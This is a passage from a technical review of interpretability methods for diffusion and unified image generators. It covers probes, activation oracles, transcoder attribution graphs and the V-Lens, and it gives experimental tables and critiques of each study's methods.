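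A partial answer comes from the denoiser's pass without the prompt, whose states also predicted the layout at the first step, though less accurately than those from the pass with the prompt. Without the prompt, the only input specific to the image is the starting noise. Either the noise already makes certain layouts more likely, or the method benefits from typical positions. The comparison with a second image would also separate these explanations.

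### When the picture can still change

Tinaz and colleagues next changed features in the bottleneck during generation to see which parts of the image could still be altered. They divided the run into an early stage (noise levels 1.0 to 0.6), a middle stage (0.6 to 0.2) and a final stage (0.2 to 0).

To move an object, they added its feature directions to the hidden states in one quarter of the image and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and all four quarters, and counted an attempt as a success if the object's centre ended up in the intended quarter. To change the style, they added one feature, such as "cartoon", at every position. They scored 1,000 pictures with CLIP and counted a change as a success if the changed version scored closer to the target style than the original.

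| Stage | Object in the intended quarter | Closer to the target style | Average gain in style similarity | Visual change from the original (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

LPIPS measures how different two images look, and 0 means no difference. The paper's text swaps the early and final style results, but its per-feature numbers average to the values in this table.

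The researchers conclude that the early stage sets the composition, the middle stage still accepts changes of style, and the final stage allows only small changes in texture. Adding a style feature early rearranged the picture without giving it the style. When they tried to put a book in the top left during the middle stage, a teacup there became a book and the large book stayed where it was. The contents of a region can still change after the layout has settled.

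The style results are easier to compare across stages than the position results because the style changes had similar strengths throughout (8, 10 and 10 on the paper's scale). For position, the strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the final stage. Some of the drop from 80% to 35% could come from the lower strength, although the middle-stage changes already distorted the pictures. Testing several strengths at every stage would show whether it did.

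The success rates for style, 69% and 78%, are modest, because a random change would move about half of the pictures closer to the target. The larger gain in similarity in the middle stage is better evidence that style is easiest to change at that stage.

### Applying the output layer to hidden states

Named features and probes return labels or maps. To get a picture from a hidden state, the most direct method would be the image version of the logit lens, in which the denoiser's own output layer processes the states of an earlier block. In a flow-matching model, the output layer $O$ normally turns the last block's states into a velocity. Applied to block $\ell$, it would give

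$$\hat z_{0,\ell} = z_t - t\,O(h_\ell),$$

which the image decoder could turn into pixels.

Taioli and colleagues used a similar method on the discarded states of image-editing models. These models process two sets of image positions together, one for the noisy latent and one for the reference image to be edited, but compute the velocity only from the noisy positions. The researchers decoded the last block's states at the reference positions as if they were a finished latent.

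In FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2, the decoded picture stayed close to the reference image throughout denoising. In Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, it already resembled the final edited picture when the latent was almost pure noise. This early resemblance was strongest in a version of the Qwen model compressed to eight steps. The evidence for this difference between the model families consists of example pictures.

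The discarded states can't influence the picture, because no later block takes them as input and only the latent passes to the next step. If the Qwen model uses a prediction at the reference positions, it must do so in earlier blocks, where the noisy positions can still attend to the reference positions. Taioli and colleagues decoded only the last layer, so their pictures show how the prediction changes over steps but not which block it forms in.

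Inner blocks are harder to decode. In the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1, the bottleneck has 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 numbers each, while the last attention layers have 64 × 64 positions with 320 numbers each, so the output layer can't process the bottleneck's states without a designed or trained conversion. Skip connections also carry information around the bottleneck, and a picture made from the bottleneck alone would lack that information.

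A transformer such as FLUX avoids the problem of size, because every block adds its update to the same running sum. But the output layer has to produce a velocity, which includes a precise estimate of the noise. Suppose the states of an inner block give only a fraction $s$ of the correct velocity. The estimate is then

$$z_t - t\,s\,v = (1 - t + ts)\,z_0 + t(1-s)\,\epsilon.$$

At $t = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, this gives 0.55 of the clean latent and 0.45 of the noise. The decoded picture would look very noisy even if the block already held the complete layout, so noise in a picture from an inner block is weak evidence that the block lacks the content.

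One possible solution is to train a separate conversion for each block and step, as the tuned lens does for language models. If the conversion is trained to predict the finished latent using squared error, it will again produce a blurred average of the possible pictures. The conversion could also learn what pictures usually look like and fill in content that the hidden state doesn't contain. To measure this, one could train the same conversion on states from unrelated images and see how good its pictures look.

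Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, start from an image and change its latent by gradient ascent to maximize the response of one chosen feature in an inner layer. The resulting picture shows what activates the feature, not what the layer holds while the model generates a particular image.

They tested this on a layer in the upward path of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Single numbers in the hidden state mostly gave unclear pictures, such as a mixture of fur, eyes and paws. Features from a sparse autoencoder worked better. One gave human figures. Another gave strokes running from top left to bottom right, which helped explain why it responded to photographs that showed very different things but shared the same diagonal composition.

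These pictures are exaggerated. The diagonal feature reached an activation of 10.6, while its maximum in normal use was 3 to 4. The method also needs a good starting image, made by strengthening the same feature during ordinary generation. Without one, it produced only noise. Part of what looks like a feature's meaning may therefore come from the starting image.

### Which blocks hold which kind of information

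Researchers who read only one block can mistake a difference in depth in the network for a difference in time in the denoising process. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram compared blocks and noise levels in the same networks. They added noise to real photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and passed them through the denoiser with an empty prompt. They then trained a small classifier to identify the breed of a cat or dog from the hidden states.

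| Denoiser | Block | Accuracy at noise level 25 | Accuracy at noise level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | Bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | Second block of the upward path | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| DiT (transformer) | Block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT (transformer) | Block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

In the U-Net, accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher at the second upward block than at the bottleneck, while changing the noise level made a difference of less than 2 points. A researcher who compared the bottleneck at one step with the upward path at another could easily mistake this effect of depth for a change over time. In the transformer, the noise level made a larger difference than depth.

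The best block also depends on the question. Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same networks and measured how consistently each feature responded to one class of image. The second upward block of the U-Net did best for pet breeds, while the bottleneck did best for broader classes, such as elephants and sailing ships. The measure is the standard deviation of the class numbers, so it depends on the order in which a dataset numbers its classes. The classifier's accuracy is more reliable evidence, and for breeds it was also highest at the second upward block.

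Accuracy fell sharply in the third upward block, where features responded more to textures such as grass. The blocks nearest the output seem to specialise in producing pixels. An output-layer lens would work best on these blocks, so it might miss distinctions that are clearest in the middle of the network.

These results describe what a block can represent when it is given an existing picture with moderate noise added. They don't show when a breed becomes readable during generation, which starts from pure noise and normally uses a prompt.

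### Tracing features through FLUX.1

In FLUX.1, text and image patches exchange information within every block. A probe can find "cat" in an image patch but can't show how that information got there. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced the routes such information takes through FLUX.1 schnell, a version that generates an image in four steps.

Besides attention, each block has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The first 19 of the model's 57 blocks have separate feed-forward parts for text and image. Mazur and colleagues approximated these parts with transcoders. A transcoder uses a small number of active features to predict a feed-forward part's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from itself. Transcoders therefore make it possible to follow features through the computation.

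For a given prompt and step, the researchers held the attention weights and normalisation scaling fixed. The input to any feature then becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution, which can be positive or negative, is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight for the route between the two. The resulting graph shows which features support or suppress the target at that step.

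A graph explains only one feature in one block at one step. When the target is an image feature, earlier features account for only 46% of its input on average, and approximation errors account for another 30%. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph shows where information moved but not why attention selected it.

In graphs for 20 image features, the text side's share of contributions fell from 89.9% at the first of the four steps to 5.4% at the last. Between the first and last matched steps, the image side's share rose from 22.1% to 93.9% in FLUX.1 dev and from 8.5% to 63.9% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the prompt stays important for longer in Stable Diffusion. Some shift is inevitable, since the image patches contain only noise at the start. By the last step, much of the information from the prompt is already in the latent.

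Interventions confirmed that timing matters. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. This model runs for only four steps, so its first two aren't equivalent to the first two of 50 in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The graphs also help explain why some colours come out wrong. Given a prompt for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. An image feature for "red" in block 10 receives positive contributions from the words "stop sign" and negative ones from "white", and the positive contributions are often larger. Mazur and colleagues tested ways of correcting this on eight such prompts with 30 seeds each, and a person who didn't know which method had produced each picture judged the results.

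| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" image feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three text features most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three text features from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over simple co-activation in changing colour was not statistically significant, but using the graph destroyed fewer objects. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find the ones they needed, so the method takes considerable manual work. It also failed completely on "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where suppressing the features associated with red removed the strawberry for all 30 random seeds. For some objects, the usual colour seems to be part of how the model represents the object, so a probe for "red" and a probe for "strawberry" may partly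 read the same information.

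## Asking questions about denoiser activations in plain language

A researcher who wants to know both the colour of a dog and the weather needs a separate probe for each. The Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) of Yamamoto and colleagues is a language model that takes any question in ordinary English about the picture a generator will produce. It answers using hidden states (also called activations) from the middle of the run. Its answers are often right even when the picture decoded at the same step is still a blur, although some of this success may come from having learned what the generator usually produces.

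### Readers for language models

The method began as a way to study language models. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states. Each training example combines hidden states with a question and its answer. For example, the states might come from a chatbot told to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone. Patchscopes, by contrast, inserts hidden states into a model that was not trained to read them. Barez and colleagues note that LatentQA addresses this problem through training, but they question how well the trained model generalises.

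Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples. Some were questions about a chatbot's instructions and some were yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, the reader had to predict the words just before or after the passage that the hidden states came from. The reader's prompt contains a placeholder token for each hidden state $v_i$. After the reader's second layer, the method adds $v_i$ to the placeholder's own state $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

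$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

These readers could recover some information that was not in the text. When Karvonen and colleagues used them on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the readers named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. But the readers were also often wrong, and they had not been trained to express uncertainty. A blog post, *building better activation oracles*, adds that some answers are too generic to be proven wrong.

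A more serious problem is text inversion. A reader may reconstruct the original text from the hidden states and then answer from that text, as any language model could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes the readers hard to evaluate. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model writes a text from the hidden state without knowing the question, and another answers from that text alone. A reader for an image generator could take a similar shortcut by working out the prompt from the hidden states and guessing from it what the picture will look like.

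### How the DAO works

Yamamoto and colleagues generated one 512 × 512 image for each of 500,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 28 denoising steps. They recorded the hidden states of the image patches after blocks 8, 14 and 20 (of 24) at steps 6, 13 and 21. The noise levels at these steps were 0.913, 0.765 and 0.465, on a scale where 1 is pure noise, so even the latest recordings come from latents that are nearly half noise.

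To answer a question, the DAO goes through four stages:

1. It arranges the 1,024 patch vectors from one block at one step in a 32 × 32 grid. Each vector has 1,536 numbers.
2. A small convolutional network shrinks the grid to 8 × 8 and converts each of the 64 remaining vectors to the 4,096 numbers that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses.
3. These 64 vectors replace 64 placeholder tokens in Llama's input, scaled to the placeholders' length. The rest of the input is text, which gives the block, the noise level and the question.
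4. Llama writes the answer.

The researchers trained the convolutional network together with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen Llama. For the first 1,000 training steps, they updated only the convolutional network, because Llama might otherwise have learned to ignore the placeholders while their contents were still meaningless. The training set had 2,499,010 question-answer pairs.

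A single DAO covers all three blocks, but each DAO is trained on only one denoising step. Accuracy was highest at or near that step and fell at more distant ones. Applying one DAO to every step therefore wouldn't show when information first becomes readable, because accuracy would partly depend on the distance from the training step. Training one DAO took about nine days on an A100 GPU, so training one for each of the 28 steps would take about eight months on a single GPU. The earliest DAO was trained on step 6, so anything it decodes accurately may have been readable sooner.

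The compression may also lose information. Each of the 64 vectors mainly summarises a region of 64 × 64 pixels, so two small birds close together may be hard for Llama to tell apart even if the denoiser represents them separately.

### Details in the prompt and details left open

There are two kinds of training and test questions. PromptQA questions have answers in the prompt. For the prompt "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell", one question is "What is the person repairing?" ImplicitQA questions are about details that the prompt leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", a question might be "What colour is the letter?" In the finished picture, it is dark green.

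Only ImplicitQA can show content forming, because it asks about details that aren't in the prompt. The denoiser receives the prompt at every step, including the first, so the hidden states can encode "bicycle" before a bicycle appears in the picture. A correct answer to a PromptQA question therefore shows only that information from the prompt has reached the image patches. The dark green of the letter isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the starting noise and the denoiser's own tendencies.

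Neither kind of question tests whether the DAO can predict a mistake. The vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the questions and was instructed to skip any point on which the picture contradicted the prompt. If the prompt "a red dog and a white cat" produced a white dog and a red cat, PromptQA should contain no question about their colours. ImplicitQA wouldn't cover the colours either, because the prompt specifies them. We therefore don't know whether the DAO could warn an operator about swapped colours. One could test this by collecting such failures and asking the DAO for the dog's colour at step 6. The answer "red" would suggest that the DAO reads the prompt, and "white" that it reads the developing picture.

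The researchers also removed questions that Luna could guess without the prompt or the picture. They removed a PromptQA question if Luna answered it correctly with at least medium confidence, but removed an ImplicitQA question only if Luna's confidence was high, so more guessable questions remained in ImplicitQA.

### Accuracy against three baselines

The test used 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions of each kind. Yamamoto and colleagues compared the DAO with a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, that answered from the decoded clean-image estimate at the same step. They also ran the DAO without hidden states, and with hidden states shuffled between questions so that most came from the wrong picture. The table gives the results at step 6, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

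| Reader | PromptQA | ImplicitQA |
|---|---|---|
| DAO without hidden states | 12.20% | 35.87% |
| DAO with shuffled hidden states | 22.20% | 37.53% |
| Vision-language model with the decoded picture | 23.97% | 43.50% |
| DAO | 55.30% | 66.60% |

The DAO scores higher on ImplicitQA than on PromptQA, but more than a third of the ImplicitQA questions can be answered without any information about the picture. Using the correct hidden states instead of shuffled ones adds 33 points on PromptQA and 29 on ImplicitQA. The higher ImplicitQA score therefore doesn't mean that the DAO reads details the prompt leaves open better than details given in the prompt.

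For steps 13 and 21, Yamamoto and colleagues published charts without exact values. The DAO beat all three baselines at both steps. Its accuracy on PromptQA stayed roughly constant from step 6 to step 21, while its accuracy on ImplicitQA tended to rise.

The DAO's 23-point lead over the vision-language model on ImplicitQA is weaker evidence than it seems that the hidden states contain information missing from the decoded picture. The DAO was trained on millions of questions about this generator's pictures. The vision-language model wasn't, and the blurred clean-image estimates are presumably unlike the images it was trained on. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the vision-language model on decoded estimates with the same questions. If it then matched the DAO, the information needed to answer the questions would have been in the decoded picture.

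Two further baselines tested whether the DAO infers the prompt and guesses the rest. One was a language model given the prompt, and the other was a vision-language model given the prompt and the decoded picture. Both scored about 80% to 90% on PromptQA, so the DAO recovers only part of the information in the prompt. On ImplicitQA, the DAO scored higher than both at every step.

Unlike the DAO, these baselines had still not been trained on examples from the generator. Suppose Stable Diffusion nearly always puts doctors in brightly lit corridors. The DAO could learn this in training, detect "doctor" in the hidden states and answer "bright" without using any information about this picture's lighting. Such tendencies could explain some of the accuracy at step 6, but they explain the later rise less well, because the prompt becomes no easier to read between steps 6 and 21. A second picture from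 the same prompt with different noise would settle this, as with the layout masks of Tinaz and colleagues. If the DAO relied only on the prompt and the generator's tendencies, it would give the same answer for both pictures even when asked about a detail on which they differ.

The choice of judge seems to matter little, since Luna and Gemini agreed on more than 90% of the DAO's answers at step 6. However, the judges compared each answer with a reference answer that Luna had written and did not look at the picture themselves, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not check the judgments against those of people. They also trained each DAO only once and studied only one generator, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary with another training run or another generator.

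Similar work by Dahary and colleagues, as described by Yamamoto and colleagues, offers some support from a different set of hidden states. Dahary's group trained a reader on the text positions of multimodal diffusion transformers and found substantial information about the final image there at early steps. Their questions covered only pictures of a single person.

### Which details become readable first

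Luna sorted the 3,000 ImplicitQA questions into 12 categories, and Yamamoto and colleagues compared the DAO's accuracy in each category across the three steps. They describe the following changes for nine of the categories.

| Category | What the questions cover | Change in accuracy from step 6 to step 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial configuration | Where objects are and how large they are | Small |
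| Lighting and weather | Brightness, light source, time of day | Small |
| Presence | Whether something is in the picture | Small |
| Viewpoint | Camera angle and distance | Small |
| Material and texture | What a door is made of, whether a road is wet | Large, mostly between steps 6 and 13 |
| Colour | Colours of objects, backgrounds or the whole picture | Large, mostly between steps 6 and 13 |
| Count | Number of people or objects | Mostly between steps 13 and 21 |
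| Identity | Species of animal, type of vehicle | Large |
| Appearance | Clothing, hair, facial expression | Large |

The researchers conclude that layout, lighting and viewpoint settle relatively early and finer details settle later. They note that this agrees with prompt-switching experiments by Görgün and colleagues. It also fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that some of the layout is predictable during the first step.

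The size of the gain is an imperfect measure of when something settles, though, because it also depends on how easy the answers are to guess. "Is the scene viewed from above?" has two possible answers, while a question about an animal's species has hundreds. A category with many yes/no questions therefore starts from a higher score and has less room to improve. For presence, the answers may also be heavily skewed towards "yes", because Luna was instructed to avoid asking about absent things in all but 3% of generations. Plotting the shuffled baseline separately for each category would show how much of the early accuracy is guessing. Plotting the prompt-only baseline this way would also help, since a prompt for a portrait already suggests a close view of a face.

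If the categories were equally large, each would have 250 questions, and an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A large gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of two categories with similar accuracies could be.

The late improvement in counting is especially hard to interpret. The denoiser may not determine the number of balloons until the second half of the run, or it may determine the number earlier in a form that the DAO can't extract. Compressing 1,024 patches into 64 vectors could easily merge small objects that are close together. Yamamoto and colleagues caution that low accuracy is ambiguous in this way in general. High accuracy at an early step, once guessing is accounted for, is therefore more informative than low accuracy.

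### Steering the generator through the DAO

Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether the DAO uses any information that affects the picture. They changed the generator so that the DAO would give a chosen answer, then checked whether the pictures changed to match.

For a pencil sketch, for example, they asked "What medium is the image made in?" and specified "Pencil" as the desired answer $a^+$ and "Photography" as the undesired one $a^-$. They then trained a LoRA adapter on the generator to minimise

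$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{softplus}\big(\ell(a_n^-)-\ell(a_n^+)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per token that the DAO assigns to an answer, and $N=3$ is the number of questions per attribute. The softplus function is close to zero when the desired answer is much more likely than the undesired one. A second term discourages changes to the DAO's answers about the subject, its position and other general properties. The DAO read only block 20 at step 6. The researchers trained each adapter on 50 prompts and then applied it at all 28 steps.

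A method can achieve any style by replacing the whole scene, so the comparison limits how much the picture may change. The researchers measured this change with DreamSim, a visual difference score, between each steered picture and the original from the same prompt and noise. For each limit, they used the steering strength with the highest success rate among those whose average DreamSim score stayed within the limit. One competing method replaced the DAO with the vision-language model and the decoded picture. The other, Concept Sliders, learns an adapter from a pair of contrasting phrases.

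| Steering method | Change up to 0.3 | Change up to 0.4 | Change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| DAO | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

These are average success rates over eight attributes with 32 test prompts each. At the tightest limit, the DAO did best on all but one of the eight, a minimal composition with a plain background, where it succeeded in 31% of pictures and Concept Sliders in 44%.

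Some of the DAO's lead over Concept Sliders at the tightest limit may come from which strengths the researchers tried. They tried six for the DAO but four for Concept Sliders, each double the one before. For watercolour, the success rate of Concept Sliders jumped from 19% to 100% when the limit rose from 0.3 to 0.4, so a strength between the ones they tried might have done well under the tighter limit. They also chose the strengths using the same prompts as for the final scores, so all the rates are probably somewhat too high.

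The vision-language model had the same six strengths as the DAO, so this comparison is more even. It almost never produced ink drawings, anime or pencil sketches at any limit. When the goal was a minimal composition, it replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display.

The DAO's success makes it unlikely that its answers rest only on meaningless patterns, since pushing the generator towards such patterns would rarely produce a recognisable pencil sketch. But as with Chen and colleagues' shifted objects, the intervention may create hidden states that don't occur in a normal run. All eight attributes concerned style, colour tone, composition, lighting or weather, so the experiment doesn't show that the DAO's answers about counts, positions or the colour of one object among several are causally relevant.

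### Swapping the components that matter most

The other causal check uses the DAO to find the parts of the denoiser that matter for an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues divided blocks 0 to 20 into 1,375 components, mostly feed-forward parts and attention heads. They counted what a head draws from text separately from what it draws from the image.

They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and two prompts, $a$ and $b$, that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. Attribution patching then estimates, without actually making the swap, how much each component contributes to the difference in the DAO's answers. The score for component $c$ is

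$$\big\langle w_c(u_a)-w_c(u_b),\ \bar g_c\big\rangle,$$

where $w_c(u_a)$ and $w_c(u_b)$ are the component's outputs in the two runs. The vector $\bar g_c$ is the average gradient of the DAO's preference for one answer over the other, taken at 32 points between the two inputs. A component scores highly if its output differs between the runs in a direction that changes the answer.

The gradient is only an approximation, so the researchers followed it with activation patching on new pairs. At every denoising step, they replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other run. A swap counted as a success if Luna judged that the picture now showed the other run's attribute and wasn't broken. As a control, they swapped randomly chosen components of the same kinds.

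| Components chosen by | Top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| Vision-language model with the decoded picture | 0.325 | 0.388 | 0.588 | 0.600 |
| DAO | 0.562 | 0.650 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

Swapping 32 components, about 2% of the total, was enough to transfer the attribute in 86% of cases. Each rate is an average over five attributes with 16 pairs each. For the main subject and the colour of a door, components found from the decoded picture worked about as well as those found with the DAO in most of the comparisons. The DAO's advantage came mostly from wetness and from whether the picture looked like a photograph, a painting or something else. At step 6, the clean-image estimate may already show a door's colour well enough to trace where it comes from.

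A high success rate doesn't mean the components are specific to the attribute. The feed-forward part of block 0 scored highly for every attribute. Since it is close to the input, swapping its output may carry over much of the other picture, including the attribute.

A follow-up experiment tested whether components are specific to an attribute by attaching the steering adapter to only eight of them. With the top eight for the target attribute, the generator produced that attribute in 34.4% of pictures on average. The rate was 16.9% with the top eight for a different attribute and 8.1% with eight random components. The difference was smaller for turning red doors blue, at 33.0% with the door's components and 24.5% with those for the main subject.

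## Drawing a single hidden state with a unified model

The V-Lens takes the hidden state of one text token in a unified model and uses the model's own image generator to turn it into a picture. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro introduced it in *The Elephant in the Question*. In their main example, a model answers "Africa" to the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" without writing the word "elephant", but the V-Lens turns the hidden state at "animal" into a picture of an elephant. The model is only processing text when it computes that state, so the result doesn't show when an elephant would appear during denoising or in a sequence of image tokens.

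*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses the name V-Lens for a different method, which estimates how states in a vision encoder affect the last layer of a language model.

### From hidden state to picture

Like the Patchscopes of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the V-Lens moves a hidden state into a new prompt. One reading takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the source text and keep the hidden state $h_{\ell,p}$ that enters layer $\ell$ at token $p$. If a word has several tokens, use the last.
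2. Centre and rescale this state so that it resembles the states that normally enter a chosen insertion layer $R$.
3. Run the model on the request "a photo of a thing" and put the rescaled state in place of the state for "thing" at layer $R$. The later layers continue from there.
4. Generate pictures from three random seeds with the model's usual settings.

The rescaling formula is

$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{Dx}{\lVert Dx\rVert}, \qquad x = h_{\ell,p} - \mu_\ell, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_\ell}\right).$$

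Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average state at layer $\ell$, so $x$ is the difference between this token's state and that average. The vector $\sigma_\ell$ gives the usual spread of each number in the state, and $D$ rescales each number to match its spread at layer $R$. The last part of the formula places the result at distance $s_R$ from the average state $\mu_R$, where $s_R$ is the median distance of states at layer $R$ from $\mu_R$.

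Suppose a state has two numbers, $x = (2, 1)$, whose spreads are 2 and 0.5 at layer $\ell$ and both 1 at layer $R$. Then $Dx = (1, 2)$. The second number is larger after the conversion, even though it started smaller, because it was larger relative to its spread at layer $\ell$.

Braun and colleagues estimated these statistics from 124 passages of ordinary text, without pictures or training. A drawback of the fixed distance is that a state barely different from the average ends up as far from it as any other, so a faint trace of an elephant could produce as vivid a picture as a strong one.

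To choose the insertion layer $R$, the researchers used 12 nouns that are easy to draw, such as "spider", "piano" and "banana". They took each noun's state from the sentence "Yesterday I saw a … on my way home" and copied it into the drawing request at the same layer. CLIP then ranked 100 concept names by how well they matched the resulting picture. The researchers chose the latest tested layer at which CLIP ranked the most nouns first. In every model, CLIP ranked all 12 first at that layer.

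| Model | How it produces images | Text layers | Insertion layer | No nouns recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Denoising, separate image weights | 28 | 8 | Layer 16 |
| Show-o2 | Denoising, shared weights | 28 | 27 | Never |
| SenseNova-U1 | Denoising, separate image weights | 42 | 24 | Layer 36 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Denoising, shared weights | 32 | 9 | Layer 21 |
| Liquid | Image tokens | 28 | 6 | Not reported |
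| Janus-Pro | Image tokens | 30 | 8 | Not reported |

Layer numbers start at 0. In BAGEL and SenseNova-U1, the image weights use the request at every layer. Inserting a state at a late layer leaves an ordinary "thing" in the earlier layers, which may be why late insertion fails in these models.

Three vision-language models judge, without seeing the source text, whether each picture shows the intended object, an alternative, both or neither. A picture succeeds if at least two judges choose the intended object alone, and a hidden state succeeds if two of its three pictures do. The judges were right on 146 of 156 labelled test pictures. Three people each checked 600 pictures and agreed with the judges on 88% to 95% of them.

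Generating one picture takes about 9 seconds in BAGEL and 110 seconds in HunyuanImage-3.0 on four GPUs. Reading one token at 14 layers with three seeds per layer would require 42 pictures, which would take about 6 minutes in BAGEL and 77 minutes in HunyuanImage-3.0.

### Other ways of moving the state

Braun and colleagues compared the V-Lens with several alternatives on new questions that describe an object without naming it, keeping only those the model answered correctly. The table gives the number of questions for which a picture showed the unnamed object.

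| What replaces "thing" | BAGEL (of 35) | Show-o2 (of 30) | SenseNova-U1 (of 39) | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself, without its state | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| The state after final normalisation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| An unchanged copy of the state | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.25 |
| The state after a Jacobian map | 9 | 12 | 6 | 0.27 |
| The state rescaled by the V-Lens | 10 | 15 | 8 | 0.33 |

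The Jacobian map carries a state to layer $R$ using averaged derivatives of the model's computation. For every method that uses a hidden state, the researchers read two tokens at six or seven layers and counted a question as a success if any of these readings succeeded. A share of 0.33 therefore means that at least one reading succeeded for 33% of the questions.

The V-Lens did better than an unchanged copy only in Show-o2. On words with two meanings, the copy did better in BAGEL (48 of 80 sentences, compared with 42 for the V-Lens) and SenseNova-U1 (54, compared with 44). The rescaling takes little compute, but whether it helps depends on the model, so the unchanged copy is worth drawing too.

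A partial correction can be worse than none. Leaving out only the source layer's average reduced the share from 0.33 to 0.14, and leaving out only the insertion layer's average reduced it to 0.13. Both are below the 0.25 for an unchanged copy.

The Diffusion Lens, by Toker and colleagues, converts states by applying the final normalisation. Here, this conversion produced states at only 8% to 10% of the usual size in SenseNova-U1 and 15% in BAGEL. Correcting the size raised the count in Show-o2 from 9 to 12 but left the other two models at 0 and 1, so the direction of their states was also wrong. Of the three models, only Show-o2 has an image generator that takes in states after the shared final normalisation.

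These results make it more plausible that some early layers hold content that final normalisation can't convert, but they don't mean that the Diffusion Lens misses most of what a text encoder holds. The Diffusion Lens passes a whole prompt to a diffusion model trained on normalised states, whereas the V-Lens puts a single token into a layer that normally receives states without final normalisation. One could test whether a text encoder's early layers hold such content by applying the V-Lens formula with the last layer as $R$. The result is hard to predict, because Won and colleagues' attempt to match means and standard deviations flattened the differences between tokens.

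### The same word in different contexts

A model could draw an elephant from the word "trunk" because of the word's usual associations rather than the question. To control for this, Braun and colleagues read the same word in two contexts and required both pictures to be right.

One test used 20 words with two meanings. For each word, a sentence used it twice, after different clues, such as a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. A second version reversed the order, and the word's score was the average of the two. The other test used 30 pairs of questions whose descriptions ended with the same word. For example, one question asked about a huge land animal with a trunk and tusks, and the other about a whiskered Arctic animal with flippers and tusks. The state of "tusks" should give an elephant for the first question and a walrus for the second.

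| Model | Both meanings shown (of 20 words) | Chance | Both unnamed objects shown (of 30 pairs) | Chance | p-value for unnamed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 12.5 | 6.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Show-o2 | 15 | 7.5 | 8 | 4 | 0.004 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 15 | 7.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.064 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.016 |
| Liquid | 12 | 6.0 | not tested | | |
| Janus-Pro | 11.5 | 5.7 | not tested | | |

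The chance levels come from randomly swapping the two correct answers within each pair and scoring the pictures again. They are half the actual scores because the pictures almost never showed the two objects the wrong way round. If context had no effect on the pictures, reversed pairs should have been as common as correct ones. The p-values for unnamed objects therefore treat each correct or reversed pair as a coin toss. BAGEL had no reversed pairs but only two correct ones, which would happen by luck a quarter of the time, so its result is inconclusive.

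The results for words with two meanings are far above chance in all six models. This task is easier because the word names both possible objects and the context only has to select one. With unnamed objects, the model has to infer an object such as an elephant from a description, and the V-Lens usually failed to show both objects in a pair. Requiring both is strict, though, since only a quarter of pairs would succeed if each state showed its object half the time, independently of the other.

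### Following the elephant through the model

To see where an unnamed object becomes visible, Braun and colleagues wrote 16 two-step questions like the one about Africa. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, for example, a model has to identify the spider and then recall that it has eight legs. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without naming the object, and read the hidden states at the last word of the description and at every token after it.

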